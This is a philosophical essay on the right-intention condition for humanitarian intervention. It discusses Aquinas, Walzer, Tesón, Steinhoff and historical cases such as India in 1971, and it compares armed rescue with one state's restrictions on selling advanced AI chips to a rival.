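# Right intention and mixed motives: what the ethics of humanitarian intervention implies for restrictions on foreign AI development

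## What is right intention, and why compare armed rescue with AI controls?

Humanitarian intervention is the use of force by outside states, without the target government's consent, to stop grave abuses of people who are not their own citizens. Just war theory, the main Western body of thought about when war is permissible, sets several conditions for any resort to force. One is right intention, which means that a state must fight in order to right the wrong that justifies the war. States that have intervened have nearly always had something to gain themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. A similar disagreement now arises over restrictions that one state places on AI development in another, since governments defend these restrictions as protection and also tend to benefit from them.

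In 1971 the Pakistani army was killing Bengali civilians on a vast scale in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Some ten million refugees crossed into India. In December India went to war, defeated the Pakistani forces in the east within two weeks and ended the killing. The war also weakened India's main rival, because Pakistan lost its eastern province. Myard (2010), in *Sadruddin Aga Khan and the 1971 East Pakistani Crisis*, describes the refugees as "alternately cause, pretext and occasion for the war". Some Indians openly acknowledged the benefit to India. Cheema, in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, quotes the strategic analyst K. Subrahmanyam, who did not speak for the government, as writing that "the breakup of Pakistan is in our interest".

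A state whose companies design the best AI chips might forbid them to sell those chips to a rival, on the grounds that the rival might use them to build weapons or AI that nobody can control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds since October 2022, though the rules have changed over time. Such a restriction may protect a great many people if the danger is real, and it also keeps the state that imposes it ahead of its rival.

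In both armed rescue and AI controls, a government says it is protecting people, imposes a burden on another state without that state's consent, and ends up stronger. Critics will suspect a pretext, meaning a public justification that is not the government's real motive. The two are worth comparing because just war theorists have argued for centuries over whether armed rescue would be wrong if such critics were right. But the comparison is limited, because refusing to sell something is not an invasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* distinguishes intervention even from sanctions, so a conclusion about armed rescue needs a further argument before it applies to restrictions on chip sales.

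### The conditions for going to war

Just war theorists reject both pacifism and the view that moral judgement has no place in war. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, Seth Lazar gives the six conditions that they typically set for resort to force:

- Just cause: there is a wrong or threat of the kind that can justify force, such as an ongoing massacre.
- Legitimate authority: whoever wages the war has the standing to wage it.
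- Right intention: whoever wages the war aims at the just cause, and does not use it as an excuse for some wrongful end.
- Reasonable prospects of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aim.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves outweighs the harm it does, once both have their proper moral weight.
- Last resort: no less harmful way of achieving the just cause is available.

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty used nearly the same six headings for humanitarian intervention in its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*. The list is usually read as requiring a war to meet every condition. Lazar thinks that only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, because a war that fails the other tests badly may still be a state's least awful option.

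Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, set only three conditions for a just war, including right intention. In the older English translation at New Advent, *Question 40. War*, those who fight must "intend the advancement of good, or the avoidance of evil". Even if a legitimate ruler declares war for a just cause, the war may still be "rendered unlawful through a wicked intention". Alfred Freddoso's modern translation, *Question 40 War*, renders the Latin *recta* as "upright" and uses "depraved" instead of "wicked". Aquinas takes his examples of such intentions from Augustine, whose list includes the desire to do harm, the thirst for vengeance and the lust for domination.

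So a war can be unjust because of its intention alone. Aquinas does not discuss a ruler who means to stop a wrong and also expects a more peaceful border afterwards. The quoted authorities condemn cruelty and aggrandisement, but they do not condemn every advantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reading on which the classic requirement allows several motives at once, provided that conquest, control of natural resources, vengeance and the like are not among them.

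Aquinas did not have humanitarian intervention in mind either. Nardin (2000), in *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention*, points out that for Aquinas a just cause was a fault that deserved punishment, and that the faults he meant were wrongs by one community against another. To justify humanitarian intervention, one must also count wrongs that a government does to its own subjects. Nardin thinks this step is easy for anyone who already sees war as a way to punish or prevent wrongs, and notes that Thomas More took it in 1516, when he wrote that the Utopians go to war, among other reasons, to free oppressed peoples from tyranny.

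### Intention, motive and outcome

Aquinas treats vengeance and the lust for domination as matters of intention, but most people would now call them motives. Modern writers usually distinguish the two. An intention is what an agent sets out to do, including the results it aims at. A motive is the further goal or feeling that leads the agent to form the intention. Both differ from the just cause, which is a fact about the world that the agent responds to, and from the outcome, which is whatever follows, whether or not the agent wanted it.

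Fernando Tesón, a legal philosopher who defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a humanitarian intervention, illustrated the distinction between intention and motive in a 2005 debate at the Carnegie Council. In his example, he tries to rescue a drowning woman because she owes him $10,000. Her danger corresponds to the just cause, his intention is to save her life, and his motive is to get his money back. The outcome is still uncertain, since she may live and never pay, or they may both drown.

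Each element can change without the others changing. A kinder rescuer would have the same intention but a better motive. If the woman was only waving to friends, the rescuer had a good intention but no cause. If the wash from a passing ferry carries her to the beach, she is saved though nobody intended it. Tesón takes the distinction from John Stuart Mill, who held that the morality of an act depends on the intention and not on the motive. But Tesón doesn't use the terms consistently. When he tells the story, he calls the rescuer's *intention* selfish, a few sentences before explaining that the hope of repayment is the motive.

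The outcome of a state's action often differs from its motives and intentions. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007), cites Vietnam's war in Cambodia and Tanzania's in Uganda, which toppled two murderous governments in 1979. On this account, both states were defending themselves, and the end of the killing was a side effect. This overlap between self-defence and rescue is unsurprising, because regimes that slaughter their own people often threaten their neighbours too. According to *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention* (2004), the most popular view is still that humanitarian motives make an intervention legitimate, and those who put results first cite the Cambodian case in reply.

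Intention and motive are harder to distinguish in a war than in a rescue from drowning. Suppose a state invades to stop a massacre and plans from the start to keep a strip of the territory. Keeping the land is part of its intention, even if it looks like a motive, because the state aims at that result. A hope that the victims will be grateful and later sign a trade treaty is more plausibly a motive. It is also unclear whose mind counts, since one cabinet minister may care about the massacre and another about gaining a harbour.

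Writers on intervention use "intention" and "motive" differently. Pattison (2026), in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, treats intentions as the purposes of an action and motives as the underlying reasons for it, and holds that only intentions decide whether an intervention is humanitarian. Coady (2002), in *The Ethics of Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, holds that the primary motive decides this. The two views may be closer than they sound, because Coady's motive is to save foreigners from their rulers, which Pattison could well describe as a purpose. Pattison also separates whether an intervention is humanitarian from whether it is justified. A humanitarian intervention can be unjustified, and a war of self-defence can be justified without being humanitarian. Right intention, as a condition on going to war, concerns whether the war is justified.

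### Why states act from mixed motives

Mixed motives are present when both self-interested and protective reasons lie behind one act. At the Carnegie Council debate Tesón's opponent was Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch, who denied that the Iraq war was a humanitarian intervention at all. They agreed on this much: governments do not act from altruism alone. Coady goes further and says that mixed motives are never absent from any area of human conduct. Coady's example is President McKinley explaining why the United States should take the Philippines. The islands could not go to France or Germany, who were commercial rivals, and the Filipinos needed Americans to educate and Christianise them. (They had been Christians for centuries.)

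States have a reason for mixed motives beyond ordinary human weakness. An individual who gives to strangers gives their own money, but a government spends its citizens' taxes and risks its soldiers' lives, and it holds both on the understanding that it will look after the people who supplied them. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* argues that a wholly disinterested state would be failing in its responsibilities. Lazar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the weaker claim that a government deciding on war may be somewhat partial to its own citizens' interests. The weaker claim seems safer, because a duty to citizens explains why their safety should count in the decision but does not show that a government may sacrifice foreigners' lives for its citizens' profit.

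*The Responsibility to Protect*, the IDRC report, calls mixed motives "a fact of life". It notes that the cost and the danger to troops may make it politically necessary for a government to claim some self-interest, however altruistic it really is. It gives avoiding an outflow of refugees as an example of an understandable interest, which closely fits India's situation in 1971. A government's public statements can therefore hide altruism as well as self-interest, because it may have to persuade voters that a rescue serves the national interest.

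Protective and self-interested reasons may not always compete. Coady complains that politicians and theorists use "national interest" very loosely, and sees no reason to define it to exclude all concern for foreigners. If a world without genocide is in every country's interest, the two kinds of reason will often coincide.

For these reasons, hardly anyone argues that motives must be pure. Chris Brown, a theorist of international relations, notes that states almost always act for several reasons, so if pure motives were required, no humanitarian intervention would ever have taken place. People still disagree about how much self-interest is tolerable, and what kind.

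### What an AI control is

AI controls are measures one state uses to restrict AI development in another, mainly by limiting access to advanced chips and computing power. Governments usually do this through export licences, which give sellers government permission to sell a controlled item abroad. To block a sale, a government requires a licence and then refuses to grant it.

Restrictions on AI development target chips because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers run the model over vast quantities of text or other data and adjust its internal numbers a little at each step. Other things being equal, more arithmetic gives a more capable model. Specialised chips perform these operations in parallel, and developers wire thousands of them together. The length of a training run is roughly the number of operations divided by the chips' combined speed. For example,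 a run of 10^25 operations takes about 29 days on ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With chips a quarter as fast, the developer needs either nearly four months or forty thousand chips and the electricity to run them.

A restriction of this sort makes training slower and more expensive, but not impossible, and it leaves the developer looking for ways around it, such as more efficient methods, rented computers in a third country, or smuggling. It also affects the use of finished models, which run on the same chips, and it affects harmless models as well as dangerous ones, because a chip that could help design a weapon could equally help read X-rays.

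Motives are hard to separate in the AI case because slowing a rival serves both the aim of protecting people from dangerous AI and the wish to stay ahead. India could in principle have stopped the killing without breaking up Pakistan, but a chip restriction that slows a rival's development of its most capable models thereby gives the state that imposes it a relative advantage.

### Three positions on right intention

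Some theorists hold that right intention is necessary, so a state that uses force for some other end acts wrongly even if it stops a massacre. Others hold that the intervener's reasons don't affect whether the act is permissible, only how we should judge the intervener. On the evidence view, motives matter because they help predict what the intervener will do.

Aquinas and the 2001 commission both consider right intention necessary, though the commission asks only that relieving suffering be the primary purpose. Roth, at the Carnegie Council, gave a concrete form to the view that intention matters as evidence. He argued that a war involves many daily decisions that affect civilians, and that a government whose dominant purpose is humanitarian is more likely to make them in the civilians' favour. Tesón is harder to place because he thinks motive is irrelevant but still requires an intention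 to liberate. Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that right intention may not matter at all, but says that if it does, its absence counts against a war and its presence never counts in favour.

The evidence view is compatible with either of the others. Someone who thinks a government's reasons don't affect whether it may withhold chips can still want to know them, if only to judge whether it will lift the restriction once the danger has passed.

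## Must protection be the main reason for intervening?

People who think right intention is necessary disagree about how much self-interest it allows. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* distinguishes an absolute version of the requirement from a relative one. Under the absolute version, the intervening state may have no selfish motives. The relative version, which is the main-purpose test, allows selfish motives as long as the protective aim ranks first.

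The absolute version would prevent a state with something to gain from using a massacre as an excuse to intervene, but it would also rule out practically every intervention, as Brown noted. The victims would suffer for it, because the states with the most to gain are often the ones best placed to help. In 1971, countries with no stake in East Pakistan had little reason to send an army there, and none did.

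Aquinas's requirement does not imply the absolute version either. Jeangène Vilmer divides right intention into a positive half, the aim of stopping suffering, and a negative half, the absence of self-interest. A state can satisfy the positive half without the negative one, just as a surgeon who operates both to cure a patient and to earn a fee still intends the cure.

### The wording of the 2001 and 2004 reports

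The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty gave the main-purpose test its best-known wording in the 2001 IDRC report: "The primary purpose of the intervention must be to halt or avert human suffering." By the commission's test, interveners may not aim to change borders or to advance one armed group's claim to self-determination. They may not make overthrowing a government a goal in itself, although they may have to disable a government that is killing its own people. They may have to occupy territory, but occupation must not be their objective, and they should commit from the start to handing the territory back. If they cannot hand it back, they should administer it temporarily under the United Nations.

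These rules concern a government's plans more than its feelings. A government can privately enjoy humiliating a rival without breaking any of them, but it breaks the first if it intends to keep a province, even if it also grieves for the victims. Two paragraphs later, however, the commission writes of the intervener's "primary motive", as if purpose and motive were the same thing.

The commission included the condition because it distrusted powerful states. It did not want "to license aggression with fine words", and without some test of purpose, a strong state could use any massacre in a neighbouring country as grounds for a war it already wanted. The commission also had an answer for citizens who think their government should look after only them. Distant crises produce refugees and spread disease and terrorism, it argued, so helping to resolve them is in every country's interest. That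 argument may persuade voters, but it makes motives harder to rank. If a government stops a massacre abroad because it believes such massacres eventually endanger its own people, it is unclear whether its main motive is protective or selfish, although its main purpose is plainly to stop the massacre.

Three years later the United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, proposed five questions for the Security Council to consider before authorising force. They cover the seriousness of the threat, proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and the balance of consequences. Under "proper purpose", the Council is to ask whether the action's primary purpose is clearly to halt or avert the threat, "whatever other purposes or motives may be involved". The Panel thus explicitly allowed mixed motives, but it expected those who propose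 a war to make its purpose clear.

The Panel's first criterion covers harm to "State or human security", with genocide and ethnic cleansing given as examples of threats internal to a state. The proper-purpose test therefore applies equally to an attack on a hostile country's nuclear weapons programme. A state that stops a massacre abroad is protecting other people, so its own security counts as a further motive. But a state that helps to destroy weapons aimed at itself is also averting the threat in question, so it passes the test even if it cares about nobody else's safety. In such cases, the test excludes ulterior aims, such as seizing an oilfield, but not a state's interest in its own security.

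The Panel also claimed less for its criterion than the commission had. It offered its questions as guidelines about legitimacy rather than legality, and did not expect them to settle every case. It argued that the Council's authority depends partly on a widespread belief that it decides on solid evidence and for the right reasons. Someone who thinks motives don't affect whether a war is permissible could still accept that argument, because a Council that seemed to approve wars for its members' convenience would soon lose its influence.

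### What "primary" could mean

Neither body explained what makes a purpose primary. Suppose a government goes to war only if its reasons for doing so together outweigh its reasons against, which weigh 10 on some scale. Concern for the victims weighs 6 and the wish to weaken a rival weighs 5, for a total of 11, so the government intervenes. If "primary" means "weightiest", it passes the main-purpose test. If the two weights were swapped, it would fail, even though it would send the same troops on the same day with the same orders.

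"Primary" might instead mean that the government would have intervened for the victims' sake alone. On this reading the government in the example fails, because its concern for the victims counts for 6, less than the 10 needed to intervene. Suppose a second government's concern for the victims counts for 12 and its rivalry for 15. It would have intervened without the rivalry, so it passes on this reading, but it fails if "primary" means "weightiest". Both readings are natural, and they give opposite verdicts on both governments.

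On a more practical reading, protection is the main purpose if it takes priority when the aims conflict. If the quickest way to defeat the rival's army is to shell a town full of the people who need rescuing, a government whose main purpose is protection will find another way. Commanders can act on this reading, and it makes the main-purpose test similar to the compatibility test, which allows selfish motives unless they work against the protective aim.

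### Why a good result might not be enough

On any reading, defenders of the test need to explain why a government's state of mind should matter if the killing stops. *The indispensable mental element of justification* (Steinhoff 2020) describes the usual defences. Some writers hold that people have a right not to be killed with bad intentions, and others hold that such killing is wrong even if it violates no right.

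Steinhoff addresses the question with a case from the law of self-defence. Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it. The shooting met every condition for justification except any that concerns Jill's state of mind. Most legal writers who discuss such cases deny that she was justified, and almost all Western legal systems require some mental element in justified self-defence. A state that invades for plunder and unknowingly ends a massacre is in the same position as Jill.

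Since that argument relies on intuition, Steinhoff offers another. Defensive force must be necessary, which means that no milder method would have worked. If necessity depends only on the facts, and not on what anybody could know, there is always a milder method, so no war would ever be necessary. Jill could have fired at the moment and angle that would knock Earl's bullet out of the air. A government could have telephoned the dictator and recited his secrets, from the location of his bunkers to what he ate yesterday, until fear drove him to negotiate. Steinhoff concludes that a usable standard has to refer to what people can reasonably believe, and recasts right intention as a knowledge requirement, under which whoever uses force must have a justified true belief that the other conditions hold.

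This is a good argument for some mental element, but it doesn't support the main-purpose test. Steinhoff thinks the mental element need only include knowledge. A government that knows about a massacre but invades chiefly to humiliate a rival would meet that requirement. We can't use Jill's case to choose between the two views because she is both ignorant and spiteful. If she had known about the planned murder but still shot Earl because of his nose, people would probably disagree much more about whether she acted permissibly.

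In *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, Alex Bellamy draws on the classic just war tradition to argue that the intervener's intentions are vital to legitimacy, in place of the usual choice between its motives and its results. This view has much in its favour. Anyone who judges by results must wait until the war is over, and will give a state credit for good luck. Tesón's creditor shows the problem with judging by motives, since we would think badly of him even if he meant to save the drowning woman and did.

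*War's Ends* (2015), a review in the magazine *America* of the philosopher James Murphy's book of the same name, gives an account of intention that fits this approach. A just cause doesn't supply an intention, because the state must still work out a response that fits the circumstances, and it may intend too little or too much. A state that bombs an airfield for one night while militias kill people in the villages intends too little, and one that plans to stay for a generation and redesign the country's economy intends too much. On this view, right intention is largely a matter of planning well, and a state can have it without being especially kind.

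### Purves and Jenkins on the readings of the criterion

If right intention means having the right plan, it may add nothing to the other conditions. In a 2016 article, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins distinguish several readings of the criterion. On one, a state has right intention if it plans to keep to the principles of just war while achieving its just cause. They argue that the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success already covers the criterion on this reading. A state that has no plan for stopping a massacre, or that plans to leave once it has captured the harbour, probably won't stop the massacre.

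The argument works well against states that intend too little, but less well against a state that plans both to end the massacre and to annex a province. Such a state may be very likely to end the massacre, particularly if it will send more troops to gain the province. To rule it out for lack of success, one would have to say that a war succeeds only if the victor takes nothing it has no right to. That builds right intention into the definition of success, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

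On another reading, the criterion concerns the motive that explains why the state went to war. Purves and Jenkins think this reading would make the criterion a serious further obstacle, since a state could meet every other condition and still fight unjustly. But they think it could lead to an infinite regress, for instance if the right motive is the desire to fight a just war. A war is just only if the state is rightly motivated, so the state would have to be motivated by the fact that it is rightly motivated, and so on.

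The main-purpose test avoids that regress because the motive it requires, the wish to stop people suffering, is defined without reference to justice. But its defenders still have to explain why this motive is the right one. A government might intervene because a treaty obliges it to, or because it would be ashamed to stand by. Neither motive is quite a wish to stop suffering, and neither seems objectionable.

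In another article, with B. J. Strawser, Purves and Jenkins argued that a decision to go to war is just only if those who make it do so for the right reasons, however much good the war does. Their difficulty in 2016 was in turning this idea into a criterion. Janzen goes further in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition* (2016) and recommends dropping the condition, arguing that it adds nothing essential to the assessment of a war. Steinhoff answered Purves, Jenkins and Janzen in *Right Intention* (2018) by defending the knowledge requirement.

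Some theorists give right intention a lesser role without dropping it. In *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, Lango (2014) recognises four core principles, each roughly a necessary condition: just cause, last resort, proportionality and noncombatant immunity. Right intention is not among them, but Lango still counts it as morally significant. A bad intention could then weigh against a war without being enough to condemn it.

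### Walzer on Cuba and India

Nardin's *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* credits Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) with rescuing the expression "humanitarian intervention" from obscurity. Walzer looked for a purely humanitarian intervention and found none, because in every case the humanitarian motive was "one among several". He took this as a reason to examine the other motives closely, not as an argument against intervening.

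Walzer's first case is the American war against Spain in Cuba in 1898. Spanish commanders were fighting a rebellion by forcing country people into garrisoned towns, where thousands died. The United States defeated Spain quickly and the survivors went home. But it also refused to recognise the rebels' government, occupied the island for three years and granted it only limited independence. Walzer denies that this was a humanitarian intervention, because the United States frustrated the purposes of the people it claimed to be helping. An intervener, he argues, must to some degree share the aims of the oppressed, or at least not stand in their way. He does not base his objection on the fact that some Americans had invested in Cuban sugar or wanted to control the approaches to a future canal. Nor does he base it on the fact that humanity was not their chief consideration, since he doubts that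 it ever is.

India did better in 1971, though its motives were no purer. They all favored a single course of action, which the Bengalis were also calling for. The Indian army left soon after its victory and imposed no political control on Bangladesh. Leaving served India's interests as much as winning did, since it spared India responsibility for a very poor and unstable country. Walzer counts the war as humanitarian because it was strictly a rescue.

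So Walzer rejects the main-purpose test, at least as a test of motives. India might well fail that test, because scholars who have studied its decisions in 1971 have generally concluded that Indira Gandhi's government used humanitarian language to cover strategic and economic goals, chiefly sending the refugees home and weakening Pakistan.

India's case is stronger if the test concerns purposes. On 9 December, with the war under way, Gandhi's adviser P. N. Haksar wrote in a confidential memo that India had no territorial designs on East Pakistan, would not use the opportunity to attack in Kashmir and would withdraw its troops quickly. A confidential memo is better evidence of a government's aims than a speech, and India's departure from Bangladesh is consistent with this one. India also had to intend to stop the killing, if only as a means, because the refugees could not safely return until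 it stopped. Nardin, who broadly agrees with Walzer, thinks this intention is what counts. In his view, an intervention is humanitarian in intent if the government directs its actions towards ending a massacre, even when its motive is self-interest.

India's intervention is harder to justify under the commission's 2001 wording. India had been helping Bengali guerrillas for months before the war, and the war made their province independent. Under a strict reading of the ban on advancing a combatant group's claim to self-determination, India was wrong to support what the victims wanted, though Walzer counts that support in its favour. The commission could reply that the ban covers only wars that aim at independence from the outset, and that by the time of the war the massacres had destroyed any chance of Bengalis living under Pakistani rule. But it would be odd for a test of protective purpose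 to depend on when the intervener began to support independence.

### Motives that the victims could endorse

If an intervener should take account of what the victims want, perhaps the victims should also have a say in what counts as a right intention. Grynaviski (2016) makes a proposal of this kind in *Intending war rightly*, arguing that four traditional accounts fail because they rest on the intervener's private reasons. Grynaviski instead treats right intentions as "public intentions". On this account, an intention is right only if the people whom the intervention is meant to help could endorse the motives behind it, and the intervener could endorse the opportunities it gives those people.

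Bengalis in 1971 could presumably endorse India's wish to send the refugees home, and probably its wish to weaken Pakistan as well, given what the Pakistani army was doing to them. Cuban rebels in 1898 could not endorse an American wish to govern Cuba. On this account, it does not matter which motive is strongest. A state moved mostly by self-interest may pass if the victims could accept that interest, while a state moved almost entirely by compassion could fail because of a minor motive, such as a desire for a permanent naval base that the local people would never agree to.

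The other half of the condition protects the intervener from being used and, indirectly, protects third parties from the people the intervener rescues. Suppose that a persecuted minority would use its liberation to massacre its former persecutors. An intervener could not endorse that opportunity, so on Grynaviski's account it would lack right intention if it intervened without doing anything to prevent the massacre.

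People in danger of death will welcome almost any rescuer, and a Bengali might have cheered the Indian army while despising its reasons for coming. It is also very hard to find out what people think of an intervener's motives under a regime that tortures dissenters. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* raises this objection to any appeal to the victims' consent, and recalls the fall of Saddam Hussein's statue in Baghdad in April 2003, when CNN showed joyful Iraqis dancing while Al Jazeera showed men upset at the sight of an American flag over the statue's face.

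Grynaviski's account can avoid some of these problems because it depends on what people could endorse rather than on a poll. But somebody then has to work out which motives are acceptable, and the obvious way is to ask whether a motive threatens the victims' interests. That method gives much the same results as the compatibility test.

### Can anyone know how a state ranks its motives?

Jeangène Vilmer's main objection to the main-purpose test is that nobody can apply it in time. Historians with access to the archives may eventually work out what moved a government most, but when the decision has to be made, outsiders have only the government's word. Suppose a stranger offers to help you, and you discover that the stranger stands to gain. The stranger admits this but insists that helping you is the main reason. You have little reason to believe it, since a dishonest stranger would say the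 same.

The commission suggested three ways to make right intention more likely: acting collectively, seeking support from the people in danger, and seeking support from other countries in the region. Jeangène Vilmer rejects all three. States can act together because their selfish interests happen to coincide. The United States listed 48 countries in its coalition for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in his view they joined for the political, strategic or economic benefits. Victims can support an intervener whose motives are entirely selfish, so their support is no evidence of its motives. Neighbouring governments may support an intervention because they want an ethnic group gone, or because a powerful state has bought their approval with aid or weapons.

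These criticisms show that none of the checks guarantees a good intention, but the commission had said only that they would help. The first check can help, because it is harder for one state to use a war for its own advantage when several states with conflicting interests must agree on how to fight it. Jeangène Vilmer answers that this works only if the others are strong enough to resist the leading power, which was not the case in 2003. That is a reason to consider who the partners are as well as how many there are. The criticism of the second check is more damaging, because victims' support may be an important condition of intervening but is very little evidence of why the intervener came.

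The objection also requires more certainty about motives than about outcomes. Jeangène Vilmer prefers to judge interventions by their outcomes, but concedes that nobody can know those in advance either, and so requires that a good effect be highly probable. If a government may go to war on a probable forecast, outsiders may surely rely on a probable judgement about its aims. Criminal courts routinely make such judgements. Whether a killing is murder often depends on what the killer intended, and juries infer that from the weapon, the preparations and what the killer did afterwards.

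States leave similar evidence, especially of their purposes. Before a war, outsiders can ask whether the force is large enough to protect anyone, whether the government has promised to give up any territory it occupies, and whether it has claimed that territory before. To judge interventions afterwards, Jeangène Vilmer looks at whether the troops secured the population before the oil wells, what weapons they used and how long they stayed. Much of this evidence comes too late to help the Security Council decide whether to authorise a war, but it can still help the Council decide whether to renew its authorisation.

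The government deciding whether to intervene can also use the test. Ministers know their own reasons better than outsiders do, and they can ask themselves whether they would still send troops if the province had no oil. This reply has limits, because ministers deceive themselves and the members of a cabinet may rank their reasons in a dozen different ways. But a moral requirement can guide those who must obey it even when nobody else can check whether they comply.

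Jeangène Vilmer drops right intention as a separate condition but keeps just cause. He argues that just cause already implies a good intention, since calling a massacre the cause of an intervention means that the state intervened because of it. If that were correct, his position might still require the unknowable ranking of motives, because one would have to know whether the massacre or something else had moved the state. Steinhoff's *Just Cause and ‘Right Intention’* keeps the two conditions apart. A massacre can give states a just cause even if no state intends to stop it. This seems right, and it means that anyone who wants to rule out wars of plunder needs a separate condition to do so.

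The objection does succeed against any version of the test that requires ranking reasons of nearly equal weight. No evidence available before the war would show which reason was heavier, and the archives might not show it afterwards either. It is much easier to find out that a government has already chosen a governor for the province it says it is going to rescue.

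## Can an intervention be permissible when its reasons are bad?

Several philosophers and lawyers deny that a war's main purpose must be to protect people. On the milder view, a state's motive doesn't matter as long as it intends to rescue people, so it may hope to gain whatever it likes. On the more radical view, its intention doesn't matter either, so it may stop a massacre while aiming at something else.

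### Mill's drowning man

The milder view rests on a footnote in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, which Tesón (2005) quotes at length in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*. Mill was answering a clergyman named Davies, who held that the rightness of saving a man from drowning depends very much on the rescuer's motive. Their dispute concerned a rescuer who pulls a man out of the water in order to torture him to death. Mill agreed that this was wrong, but denied that the motive made it wrong. He argued that the torturer's intention differs from an ordinary rescuer's, and so his act does too, because he pulls the man out only in order to do something worse than letting him drown. A motive, Mill wrote, "when it makes no difference in the act, makes none in the morality", though it does affect what we should think of the person.

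Tesón adapts this to two cases about slavery. Kevin is holding Trevor as a slave, and John gets Trevor away from him. In the first case, John wants Trevor to repay a loan. Tesón counts this as a rescue with a mercenary motive, so John did a good thing even if we don't admire him. In the second, John means to keep Trevor as his own slave. Tesón says this was never a rescue, because John intended only to take Kevin's place.

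Criminal courts make a similar distinction. A man who robs a shop to feed his family is still guilty of robbery, though the judge may give him a lighter sentence. Tesón argues that if a good motive can't make a crime innocent, a bad one shouldn't make a rescue criminal. He imagines a leader who stops a genocide in a neighbouring country because he thinks it will get him re-elected. A rule that required good motives would forbid that war, which Tesón takes as a reason to reject the rule.

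Tesón accepts the same conclusion about a thief who overthrows a tyrant to steal the tyrant's fortune, and who can only get the money by holding free elections and helping to set up a government that respects human rights. He thinks the overthrow was justified, although the people should get their money back and may punish the thief. The thief freed the country only as a means to the theft, but he did intend to free it. On this view, an intervention can be justified even if the state doesn't care about the people it rescues, as long as it intends to rescue them.

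### Where intention ends and motive begins

The problem with the milder view is that the line between intention and motive depends on how we describe the act. Tesón counts the consequences that an agent wills as part of the intention, and defines a motive as a further goal that the agent wants to accomplish with the act. But such a goal is also a consequence that the agent wills. John wills the repayment of his loan in one case just as he wills Trevor's servitude in the other. We could say that in the second case John intended to get Trevor away from Kevin, and his motive was to acquire a servant. Tesón calls such a description inaccurate, but he needs a reason that doesn't also apply to the loan.

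One of Tesón's footnotes suggests a test for telling motives from intentions. He treats the American hope of becoming safer by spreading liberal government through the Middle East as a motive for the Iraq war, not part of the intention, because Iraqis would have been liberated even if that hope had failed. By this test, a goal is merely a motive if the act can succeed without achieving it. Repayment of the loan is then a motive, since Trevor is free whether or not he ever pays. But the test also makes John's plan to enslave Trevor a motive, because if Trevor slipped away from John on the first night, the plan would fail and Trevor would be free of both men.

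A better way to separate the cases is to ask whether John's further goal is consistent with what Trevor needs. Trevor can repay a loan and still be free, but he can't be free if he is John's slave. The distinction then depends on how John's goal relates to Trevor's good, rather than on a difference between two parts of John's mind, which makes Tesón's position much closer to the compatibility test than it first appears.

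Mill's wording allows for this too, since he says motive is irrelevant *when it makes no difference in the act*. A wish to control a harbour may lead a government to attack the harbour first, or to install a local ruler who will lease it cheaply. The motive has then changed what the government does, and Mill's footnote gives us no reason to ignore that change.

Another of Tesón's examples casts doubt on the requirement of intention. I free a hostage and explain that I thought the kidnapper was about to kill me, a belief that was mistaken and unreasonable. Tesón says the rescue is still justified. He uses the example only to argue that a government can publicly give the wrong justification for a war that has a good one. But if my explanation was true, I intended to defend myself, not to free the hostage. If the rescue was still justified, it is hard to see why a state must intend to rescue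 people for its intervention to be justified.

### Vietnam's war in Cambodia

Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, after the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly attacked across the border. Pol Pot's government had killed well over a million Cambodians in less than four years through executions, forced labour and starvation. The Vietnamese army took Phnom Penh in January 1979, installed a friendly government and stayed for about ten years. In *Saving Strangers* (2000), Nicholas Wheeler accepts the invasion as a humanitarian intervention. Tesón has doubts, because Vietnam removed a murderous government "only to impose its own harsh dictatorship".

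Two people could agree on what Vietnam's leaders were thinking and still disagree about how much credit Vietnam deserves for intervening in Cambodia. Vietnam stopped the mass killing but did not liberate the Cambodians, so the answer depends on which of these the intervention was supposed to do. Tesón's account of humanitarian intervention is about ending severe tyranny or anarchy. He says that to liberate the victims, an intervener must not only topple the tyrant but also help them establish free institutions and avoid frustrating their freedom. Wheeler is concerned with emergencies in which people are dying in large numbers, and someone who starts from that concern will give Vietnam more credit.

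Mill's footnote doesn't help Tesón much here. Mill condemned the torturer because what he planned was far worse than leaving the man to drown. Tesón stretches this to plans that are equally bad, which covers the case of Trevor, who exchanges one master for another. But the government that Vietnam installed, though repressive, did not kill on nearly the Khmer Rouge's scale. A closer parallel would be a John who takes Trevor from a master about to kill him and then makes him work without pay. John wrongs Trevor by keeping him, but it would be strange to say he should have left Trevor where he was.

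One could therefore judge the invasion and the occupation separately, and say that Vietnam was permitted to remove the Khmer Rouge but not to run the country afterwards. But the two cannot be fully separated, because Khmer Rouge forces went on fighting from the Thai border and might have returned if Vietnam had withdrawn early. Some of the occupation may have been necessary to the rescue, though part of it may also have been domination.

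### Frowe's two criteria

If a state can save people without meaning to, perhaps we should judge its intervention without considering its intentions. Frowe (2014), in *Judging armed humanitarian intervention*, bases permissibility on two criteria. First, the intervention must have a sound justification, meaning that military force is proportionate and is the only way to avert widespread and serious rights violations that are under way or threatened. A state can meet this criterion before the war begins. Second, observers must be able to reasonably expect the interveners' actions to help, which depends largely on how the interveners behave during the war.

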